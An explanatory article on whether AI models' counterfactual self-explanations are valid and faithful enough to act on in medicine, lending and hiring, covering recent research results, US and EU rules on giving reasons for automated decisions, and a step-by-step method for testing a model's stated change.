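# Acting on an AI model's stated reasons: whether the suggested changes work in medicine, credit and hiring

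## What it means to act on a model's stated reasons

AI models now help decide who gets a loan, which applicants an employer interviews and which patients a doctor considers at risk. People who receive such a decision often ask for the reason, and many treat the answer as advice. They pay down the debt it mentions, study for the missing qualification or start a treatment. Whether that is sensible depends on what kind of claim the explanation makes, and the same sentence can be read as more than one kind.

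*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, is given the record of a 60-year-old man whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 135 mmHg. The model rates him at high risk of developing heart disease. A clinician asks what would have had to be different for the model to predict low risk, and its answer is a systolic pressure of 110.

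The clinician could take this as a claim about the model, that it would give a low rating if the same record had 110 in place of 135. That is all the sentence literally means, and it may be false, but anyone with access to the model can check it in a minute. She could also take it as a claim about the man's body, that his blood pressure is what endangers his heart and that he would be safer at 110. Querying the model can't settle that. Or she could take it as an instruction to lower his pressure by 25 points. But a man whose pressure has always been 110 may differ in many ways from a man who gets there on tablets, and the tablets have other effects.

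Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction for credit in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*. Recourse means the actions by which a person can reverse an unfavourable automated decision. In their example, a software engineer whose bank has refused her a mortgage asks why, and what she can do about it. They interpret the first question as asking which profile would have got the loan, and the second as asking which actions would have given her that profile. Finding the profile requires knowing only how the model's inputs relate to its outputs, but finding the actions also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another in the world.

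### Validity and faithfulness

The answer about the man's blood pressure is a self-explanation, which is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. It is also a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Many self-explanations are not counterfactual. For example, "high risk because of his age and blood pressure" gives reasons without saying what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual written by the same model that made the decision is called a self-generated counterfactual.

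The model rates some combinations of age, pressure and cholesterol as high risk and others as low, and the decision boundary is the line between them. Suppose that, with the rest of the man's record unchanged, the rating switches to low just below 128. The explanation that gave 110 is then valid, because the same model rates the changed record as low risk when given it in a new conversation. A new conversation is needed because the original prediction can bias the second one if it is still in the text the model is processing. An answer of 132 would be invalid. An answer of 127 would be valid and also minimal, because it is the smallest whole-number change that alters the rating. The difference between 127 and 110 matters to a patient, since a drop of 8 points and a drop of 25 may call for quite different treatment.

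Validity concerns only inputs and outputs, whereas faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

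Nobody can read a large model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies to measure faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, a property called simulatability. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, had already objected that tests of outputs alone check whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether an explanation reflects the process inside it. The disagreement is unresolved, and a recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". A borrower who wants to know what the model will do with her next application can mostly rely on a behavioural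 test.

Research papers may use these terms differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for the share of counterfactuals that flip the model's own prediction, which is a measure of validity. A high score doesn't show that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, which is the harder question of faithfulness.

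### Where counterfactual explanations came from

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision without describing the model's internal logic, by stating which external facts would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For example, a lender that turns down someone earning £30,000 a year would explain that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the European Union's new data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it created no binding right. They also thought that the usual kind of explanation, an account of the model's internal logic, was hard to produce, of doubtful use to a layperson and unwelcome to companies with trade secrets.

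They took the idea from philosophy, where one way to explain a belief is to name something without which the person would not hold it. Such an explanation describes only what somebody believes, and they acknowledged that the belief "need not reflect reality". Their example is a person who thinks someone more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model also favoured Capricorns, a counterfactual about star signs would describe the model accurately, even though star signs don't make anyone more trustworthy.

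From the start, Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result from the current model. Yet their method uses no causal model and treats each variable as if it could change independently of the others. They defended this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their own data, where causes hardly matter. They allowed that counterfactuals from a causal model might help medical professionals who are choosing an intervention for an at-risk patient, as the clinician with the 60-year-old man is.

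European law has since moved towards their proposal. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR affords "a genuine right to an explanation", and that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result as sufficiently transparent. It said the main purpose of this right was to let people express their view and contest the decision. An explanation can be good enough for that purpose and still be a poor basis for planning what to do over the next two years.

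### A search algorithm and a model explaining itself

Wachter and colleagues did not ask the model to explain itself. They had in mind a separate algorithm working on a scoring model, the conventional kind of program that turns a fixed list of figures, such as income, debts and years in a job, into a score. Write f for the model, x for the person's actual figures and y′ for the score she would like. The algorithm looks for altered figures x′ that minimise

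λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the altered figures produce a score far from the target, and d measures how far those figures are from the real ones. The algorithm keeps the model fixed, adjusts x′, raises the weight λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies across people, then adding up the results. This puts pounds of income and years of employment on the same scale and tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

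This kind of search tests each answer on the model, so a counterfactual it finds is valid for the model as it was at the time. It may still be useless as advice. In one worked example, a woman learns from a model of diabetes risk that her score would be 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. The figures are exact, but she can't tell from them what to do.

A language model that explains itself doesn't test the change it suggests before answering, unless someone has set it up to rerun the changed record. The search method guarantees that its counterfactuals are valid, meaning that the suggested change would alter the model's output, but researchers have had to run separate experiments to find out how often counterfactuals written by language models are valid. Success with scoring models and search algorithms is therefore no evidence that language models describe themselves correctly.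 The two cases are alike only in what happens after a person receives the explanation and tries to act on it.

### Five questions before acting

Someone who is thinking of acting on an explanation has five things to find out:

1. Would the model decide differently on the changed input?
2. What did the explanation leave out?
3. Can the person make the change, and what else moves with it?
4. Does the real outcome improve?
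5. Will the advice hold at the next decision?

A bad answer from the model is not a reason to act, but there may be other reasons. Lowering the man's blood pressure may be good for him even if the figure of 110 is wrong, because his doctor can have other grounds for doing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view, that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". It adds that a faithful explanation may still be too technical, or too far from the user's task, to support a decision. A good answer to one question also does not show that the model will answer the next one well.

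If the clinician reruns the record at 110 and the rating drops, the explanation is valid, but it may still have left out the man's age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age but who get opposite answers from the model, so age affects the answer whether or not the explanation mentions it. If the rating switches at 128 for a man of 60, it might switch at 118 for a man of 63, and a treatment plan aimed at 127 would then not lower the rating at 63. Wachter and colleagues similarly warned that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

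Suppose a lender gives a complete explanation. It discloses that its model uses income and length of employment, and adds that another $5,000 a year would have secured the loan. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that if the applicant gets the money by moving to a better-paid job, her length of employment resets to zero and the model may still reject her. If she waits for a raise instead, her time in the job also grows, and a raise of less than $5,000 may be enough. The counterfactual changes only her income, but both ways of earning more also change her length of employment, which is why researchers on recourse use causal models of what an action does.

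A change can also be easy to make and get the desired decision without doing any good. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors without a recent test have Covid, so that it can keep out those at high risk. An infected visitor who takes cough drops may suppress the symptom the model relies on, which changes the prediction without curing the infection. The paper uses "acceptance" for a better decision from the model and "improvement" for a better state in the world. A loan applicant may want little more than acceptance, at least until repayments are due, but a low-risk rating doesn't help a patient unless the risk has fallen.

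Real improvement does not guarantee a favorable decision next time. A borrower may spend eighteen months paying down debt and become much more likely to repay, but by then the lender may have retrained its model after a recession and raised its requirements. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, and that borrowers who follow the explanations can shift the data and prompt a retraining.

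*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that last possibility with a model that screens candidates for software engineering interviews. Advice has performative validity if it still works after the company has retrained the model on people who followed it. Rejected candidates might be told to earn a master's degree, or to post code more regularly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The degree teaches them something, so a retrained model will probably keep rewarding it. GitHub activity is easy to fake with tools that post automatically every day. Once many candidates use such tools, activity no longer indicates ability, and the next version of the model may ignore it. A candidate who faked activity didn't become a better programmer, and after retraining may no longer get an interview either.

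The borrower who paid down her debt has a better complaint, since she followed through on the change specified in the explanation and it made her a safer customer. For people in her position, Wachter and colleagues suggested that the lender could agree by contract to grant the loan to anyone who makes the specified changes within a set period.

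## What borrowers, job applicants and patients are told

US lenders must give reasons when they turn someone down, though they don't have to offer the kind of contract that Wachter and colleagues suggested. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the detailed rules under it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes those rules and an official commentary on how to follow them.

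A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it turns her down, it must send specific reasons or tell her she has a right to them. The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these to be the principal reasons and to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to tell her so, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

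The rules are much looser about the information an applicant would need to plan. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without telling her that she hasn't lived at her address long enough, or how long would be enough.

A rejected loan applicant may also get two similar lists, one explaining her credit score and the other giving the lender's reasons for its decision. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender's reasons may differ from these factors, and the CFPB does not accept the factors as a substitute for the reasons. An applicant who addresses only the score factors could raise her score and still not meet the lender's criteria.

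### How a scorecard produces reasons

Lenders have traditionally made these decisions with a scorecard, a table that awards points for each fact about an applicant. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. Each factor has a reason code, a short label that the lender's software turns into a phrase on the denial notice. The software chooses the codes for the factors on which the applicant lost the most points.

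That requires something to compare her with, and the CFPB accepts two comparisons. A lender can use the average points, factor by factor, of applicants who reached the pass mark or came in slightly above it. Or it can use the averages for all applicants. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants who just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
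|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 76 | 16 | 98 | 38 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 25 | 51 | 26 | 53 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 25 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | | 236 | |

The applicant's biggest problem is her card balances when she is compared with people who barely passed, but her payment history when she is compared with everyone. Both answers come from the same scorecard, and both are accurate and lawful.

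Suppose the notice lists card balances first and she pays them down until she earns the 51 points of a typical applicant who just passed. Her total rises from 150 to 176, and the lender refuses her again. If she also brings her payment history up to that group's level, she reaches 192 and is still refused. But if the scorecard gives 80 points to people who use less than a tenth of their card limits, paying the balances down that far would take her to 205, and she would get the loan without changing anything else. The notice doesn't include that figure. Even if it did, she would have to consider what else might change while she was finding the money, the problem Barocas and colleagues raised about pay and time in a job.

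A reason code identifies a factor on which the applicant compared badly with other people, but improving that factor may not be enough to change the decision, so the code is not a counterfactual explanation. Automatic denial is the useful exception. Some lenders, for example, refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy regardless of the rest of their file, and the commentary requires them to disclose that specific factor. An applicant who gets such a notice at least knows that paying down her cards would not change the lender's decision.

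### When a language model writes the reasons

Reason codes have faults, but they are calculated from the same scorecard points as the decision, so an auditor with the scorecard and the application can recalculate them and find any that are wrong.

Suppose instead that a lender gives the whole application to a language model, which recommends a refusal, and then asks the model for its principal reasons. The answer might well be "high card balances and limited credit history", in the style of a denial notice. But there is no table of points behind it, so nobody can look up how much the balances counted, or whether the model gave weight to something it didn't mention, such as the applicant's neighborhood. The law requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors actually considered. For a self-explanation, that nearly amounts to requiring faithfulness, which researchers can only measure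 indirectly. A lender whose only evidence is the model's explanation would have trouble proving that it had met the standard.

The risk is much smaller if the scorecard makes the decision and the language model only rewrites the codes in friendlier English, because staff can compare the letter with the codes. Many lenders instead use machine-learning models that have no simple table of points, and a separate program estimates how much each factor contributed to the score. Those estimates can also be wrong, but they are calculated from the scoring model rather than taken from the model's description of itself.

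The CFPB's commentary covers lenders that score an application and then have a person review it. If the applicant passes the scoring but fails the review, the lender must give reasons from the review, even if both stages considered the same facts. By the same logic, if she passes the scorecard but is denied because a language model flagged something in her bank statements, the scorecard's reason codes are the wrong ones to send. The lender needs an accurate account of why the model flagged it, which is the hardest part of the process to reconstruct.

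### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders still had to give specific reasons when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular in 2023 addressed the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reported the agency's position that lenders could not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically identify their own.

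Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both among the 67 guidance documents withdrawn on May 12, 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gave general grounds for the whole batch. It wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and did not argue that complex algorithms excuse a lender from giving reasons.

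The duty never depended on the circulars. The rule about the checklist, for example, is in an appendix to Regulation B. In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates on August 24, 2026, a lender whose real reasons are missing from the form does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" could lead the applicant to collect references that the lender will ignore. This is one of the few places where the rules come close to addressing whether a reason would help someone who acted on it.

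The CFPB then rewrote parts of Regulation B in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes: the rule removes liability for neutral policies that fall harder on a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts lending programs aimed at disadvantaged groups. The list does not include any change to the duty to give reasons. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, lists the provisions on denial notices among those left untouched.

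Opponents have challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced another suit in Massachusetts on October 29. Both suits are about discrimination and access to credit, so a borrower's right to reasons doesn't depend on either. But the chance that the CFPB will step in if those reasons are wrong has changed. The agency said in 2025 that it would enforce only what statutes require and would not prioritize cases against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

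### Explanations under European law

In Europe the main right comes from data protection law, so it applies to employers and phone companies as well as lenders. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract, shows how badly this right can work in practice.

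The credit assessment firm gave the customer, known in the case as CK, a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation appeared to be false. According to the Austrian court that referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the information CK received showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Another Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that the firm owed her a better explanation. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had supplied nothing further.

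An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what CK would need, including the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The intervals would have been most useful to anyone hoping for a different answer, since they show how far a figure must move before the score changes. The expert also wanted the firm to provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's account.

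In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The company may also tell her how different data would have changed the result, but the Court said only that this "could in particular be appropriate", so a company can comply in other ways. If the company pleads trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person gets to see. CK might therefore never see the thresholds herself, but somebody independent could check that the company's description was true.

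Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, people can ask a company or public body to explain a decision that significantly and adversely affects them if it was based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for credit scoring and recruitment. This right applies even if a human made the final decision. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the company or public body to tell people what would have changed the result.

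Under the Act as passed, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act's implementation, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites as part of a wider worry about overregulating AI. The European Commission's original proposal for the delay would have postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, without changing the date for Article 86. Because Article 86 covers only decisions made with such systems, the right may be hard to use before the rules for those systems apply. For now, the GDPR is a more reliable basis for someone in Europe who wants an explanation.

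### What rejected job applicants learn

American employers have no general duty to give reasons for a rejection, as lenders do under Regulation B. A rejected applicant typically gets a short email thanking her for her interest, with no mention of whether software scored her application, what the score was or what it was based on.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in federal court in San Francisco, gives some idea of what is behind those emails. Workday sells software that employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes one of the disputed tools, which compares the skills in an applicant's CV with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

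The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and it will hear arguments about a full class action on March 9, 2027. But it has already said that Workday may be responsible for what its own AI does, while employers are responsible for screening on criteria they chose. A rejected applicant can't tell which of the two stopped her. Describing the same skills in different words might help if she was rejected because of how the AI read her CV, but not if the employer required a license she doesn't hold.

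Even litigation has given the applicants little information. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that Workday did not control it. The court also held that legal privilege covers Workday's tests of the matching tool for bias, because the company's lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants argue that an AI hiring company's assessments of candidates are consumer reports, legally similar to the files that credit bureaus keep. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to see the assessments and dispute mistakes in them. The CFPB took a similar view of algorithmic hiring scores in a 2024 circular, but withdrew it along with other guidance in May 2025.

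Even if the applicants won, they would not be given reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that rejects someone because of a consumer report has to send a notice identifying the agency that supplied the report. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of these notices, the company must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. An applicant might discover that her file lists a job she never held and get that corrected, but she would not find out whether the mistake was why she did not get an interview.

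The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes a little further and covers hiring, lending, health care and several other areas. A company that makes an adverse decision with material help from automated technology has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role. The person can ask for the name of the tool and the types and sources of personal data used, and can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a job applicant could correct the dates of a previous job but couldn't demand a better match rating.

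She can also ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output. The law does not require companies to give the applicant those factors or tell her what would have changed the result. It replaced a 2024 Colorado act that would have required companies to disclose their principal reasons. The state's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules, and *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they cover when a company may decline a request for human review.

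### Doctors, patients and chatbots

Patients usually aren't told when a model rates them as high risk. The rating goes to a clinician, often with a rationale, and the clinician decides what to do with it. US law gives software companies a reason to supply that rationale. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. This condition doesn't require evidence that patients do better when doctors follow the rationale.

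Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the use of a language model in 15 Nairobi clinics over nearly 40,000 patient visits. The model read clinicians' notes during the visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal, with comments on what might be wrong. Clinicians had to look at a red signal before going on. They could then check the comment against the patient in front of them, which a borrower with a denial letter can't do. But this only checks the medical advice, which can be good even when the comment is a poor account of why the model raised the alarm.

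Many patients ask AI models about their health without involving a clinician. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health care. That figure includes questions about insurance and paperwork, so it doesn't measure how many people changed a diet or a treatment because of an answer.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and his doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. They never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide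 and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning.

The man wanted advice and, as far as anyone knows, was not asking the model to explain a decision, so his case is evidence about bad advice, not unfaithful self-explanation. But a single conversation can easily involve both. Someone pastes in his test results, the model tells him that his risk of heart disease is high, and he asks what he should change. The reply may mix an explanation of the model's rating with general medical knowledge, and the wording doesn't show which is which.

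### What the duties test

Most of these rules address whether a person received an explanation and whether it was true. Regulation B is the strictest on accuracy, because an examiner can compare the notice with the factors the lender scored. The European cases address whether people can understand a decision well enough to contest it. Colorado's new law focuses mainly on disclosing the technology's role and giving people a way to correct their data. These aims are reasonable, particularly for someone who thinks the decision was a mistake. If a lender accidentally counted another person's debts, it should correct the file, and the applicant shouldn't have to change anything about her life.

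The rules do much less for someone who accepts the decision and wants a different one next time. The borrower in the scorecard example got an accurate, lawful notice, paid down her card balances to the level of people who narrowly passed, and was still 24 points short. The lender could have found this out before sending the notice by rerunning the scorecard with the lower balances, but Regulation B didn't require it to.

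## Check that the stated change alters the model's decision

Anyone who can use a language model can test its explanation much as a lender can rerun a scorecard, by making the change and asking again. The clinician whose patient has a systolic pressure of 135 can check the model's figure of 110 in four steps:

1. Save the exact text the model received, including any instructions, along with its answer.
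2. Ask, in the same conversation, what change to the record would have produced the other answer.
3. Copy the original text, replace 135 with 110 and leave everything else alone.
4. Start a new conversation with the same model and submit the edited text.

If the model rates the patient as low risk once the stated change is entered, the explanation is valid. Otherwise, the clinician learns before prescribing anything that the explanation is invalid.

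Researchers run the same steps thousands of times to score language models. Kalyvas and colleagues adapted their version from *Are self-explanations from large language models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). Mayne, Kearns and colleagues credit that paper with introducing self-generated counterfactuals.

The clinician needs a specific figure to test, so if the model answers "lower blood pressure", she has to ask for a number. She also needs to keep the model version and settings the same. If she is using a chatbot that carries memories between conversations, she should switch that feature off.

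A single changed answer could also be chance, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short piece of code does. After the researchers renamed two variables in the code, 1 of 30 did. They counted an edit as changing the model's behavior only if the rate of that behavior changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it changed by 15 or less.

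Ten runs of each version would be plenty for the clinician. If the model rates the man as high risk nine times out of ten at 135 and once out of ten at 110, the explanation passes the test. If the counts are six and four, the model's ratings of him were inconsistent even before the change, so there isn't much of a decision to explain.

A rejected borrower usually can't run this check because she has no access to the lender's model or the instructions the lender wrote for it. Pasting her application into a public chatbot would test only that chatbot. She can, however, ask whether the lender ran the check.

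### Why the repeat needs a new conversation

Skipping step 4 and asking the model about the edited record in the same conversation distorts the result. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured the size of this distortion. They tested seven openly available language models on six sets of questions, from film reviews to school arithmetic. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its own answer would change to a specified alternative, and then answered the rewritten question both with and without the earlier exchange in view.

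One of the arithmetic problems is about a box of sweets whose weight goes up in stages, and a Llama model from Meta correctly answered 16 pounds. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked the model to revise the problem so that it would answer 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem afresh, the model answered 26, which was neither the target nor the correct answer.

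The earlier exchange had a large effect on many of the scores. These are some of the bigger shifts, with each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

| Model and task | Valid in a new conversation | Valid with the earlier exchange in view |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, arithmetic | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B, arithmetic | 6% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B, predicting income | 53% | 99% |
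| DeepSeek-R1 32B, film reviews | 92% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes-or-no decisions about people | 33% | 9% |

The arithmetic rows are the most revealing because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on the target. A model that hits its target 86% of the time when the earlier exchange is in view, and never when it isn't, is probably just repeating the target number. A clinician who checks the figure of 110 in the old conversation may likewise get back the answer the model already predicted. The effect is reversed in the last two rows, so she can't correct for it by being a bit more skeptical.

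The original conversation is still the right place to ask the model for the change (step 2). Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking, across ten models and two tasks. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the suggested changes flipped the model's decision most often when the request was made in the same conversation as the original prediction.

### Measuring how far a change overshoots

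If the rating switches just below 128, changes to 110 and to 90 both pass the test. To see how much of a suggested change was unnecessary, the clinician has to compare it with the minimal counterfactual, the closest input that gets a different decision.

With several features in different units, "closest" needs a definition. Mayne and colleagues use Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971. For each feature, divide the size of the change by that feature's full range, then take the average over all the features:

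d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features, and xₖ and x′ₖ are the original and altered values of feature k. A yes-or-no feature contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. The distance ranges from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for inputs at opposite extremes on every feature.

In one of their tasks, a model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area (500 to 10,000 square feet), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4) and floors (1 to 4). Suppose the model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million, and that the nearest house it places above that price differs only in having 5,000 square feet. The extra 2,000 square feet is 2,000/9,500 of the range, or about 0.21. The other three features are unchanged, so the distance, averaged over the four features,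 is about 0.05.

Excess distance is the distance to the suggested input minus the distance to the minimal counterfactual. For four answers the model might give:

| Suggested house | Distance | Model's new answer | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 sq ft, otherwise the same | 0.026 | Below $1.5 million | None, because the answer is invalid |
| 5,000 sq ft, otherwise the same | 0.053 | Above | 0 |
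| 7,000 sq ft, otherwise the same | 0.105 | Above | 0.053 |
| 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.643 | Above | 0.590 |

Gower distance is useful for testing how well a model can locate its own decision boundary, but it does not measure cost or effort. Adding one bedroom counts as a larger change (0.0625) than adding 2,000 square feet, even though the square footage would cost more to build. A person choosing what to do would need a different measure.

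### Seven models and three complete tables

Finding the minimal counterfactual requires knowing how the model would decide on every nearby input, which isn't feasible for an ordinary loan application or medical record. Mayne and colleagues therefore used very small tasks. Besides house prices, they asked models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from age and education, and whether a patient has heart disease from age, sex, systolic pressure and cholesterol. They restricted each feature to a short list of values and recorded each model's decision on every possible combination, which came to 1,600 houses, 1,920 people and 1,936 patients.

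They did this with seven language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Whether the models were right about house prices didn't matter, because the explanations were supposed to describe the models' own predictions.

For every input, they then asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would change to the other one. In one version of the request, they asked for any revision that would do this. In another, they asked for the smallest one, explained how to calculate Gower distance, and told the model that the revision should fall just across its decision boundary. They looked up each revision on the map to see whether it changed the model's answer.

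| Task | Valid when asked for any change (average of seven models) | Valid when asked for the smallest change (average of seven models) | o3's excess distance, any change | o3's excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 36.3% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

o3 scored 100% on all three tasks in the first column of percentages, but its changes were much larger than necessary. Its excess distance of 0.50 on the heart disease task means that it overshot the boundary by half the greatest distance possible. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Anybody who knows that big houses cost more could safely make that choice,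 so it shows almost nothing about where o3's decision boundary lies.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models mostly suggested changes too small to alter their decisions. Average validity on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The best result on any task was 67%, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income, and the worst were around 10%. The excess distances in the last column are tiny, but they cover only the answers that did alter the decision.

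Some fall in validity was bound to happen, because a change aimed exactly at the decision boundary, with small random errors, will fall short about half the time. The models' changes fell short 64% to 80% of the time, depending on the task, so their errors leaned toward changing too little.

The models found the exact minimal counterfactual only 2.89% of the time when asked for any counterfactual and 14.9% of the time when asked for the minimal one. No model exceeded 32% on any task. The tasks were also easy, with two to four features and a list of permitted values, while a real application form leaves far more room for error.

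### Ruling out simpler explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations might fail because the models have no stable boundary between one answer and the other. They wrote the income question in 50 different ways and put every version to Llama 3.3 70B, with the randomness of its answers increased. Its predictions hardly varied except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the explanations that had failed under the original wording, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

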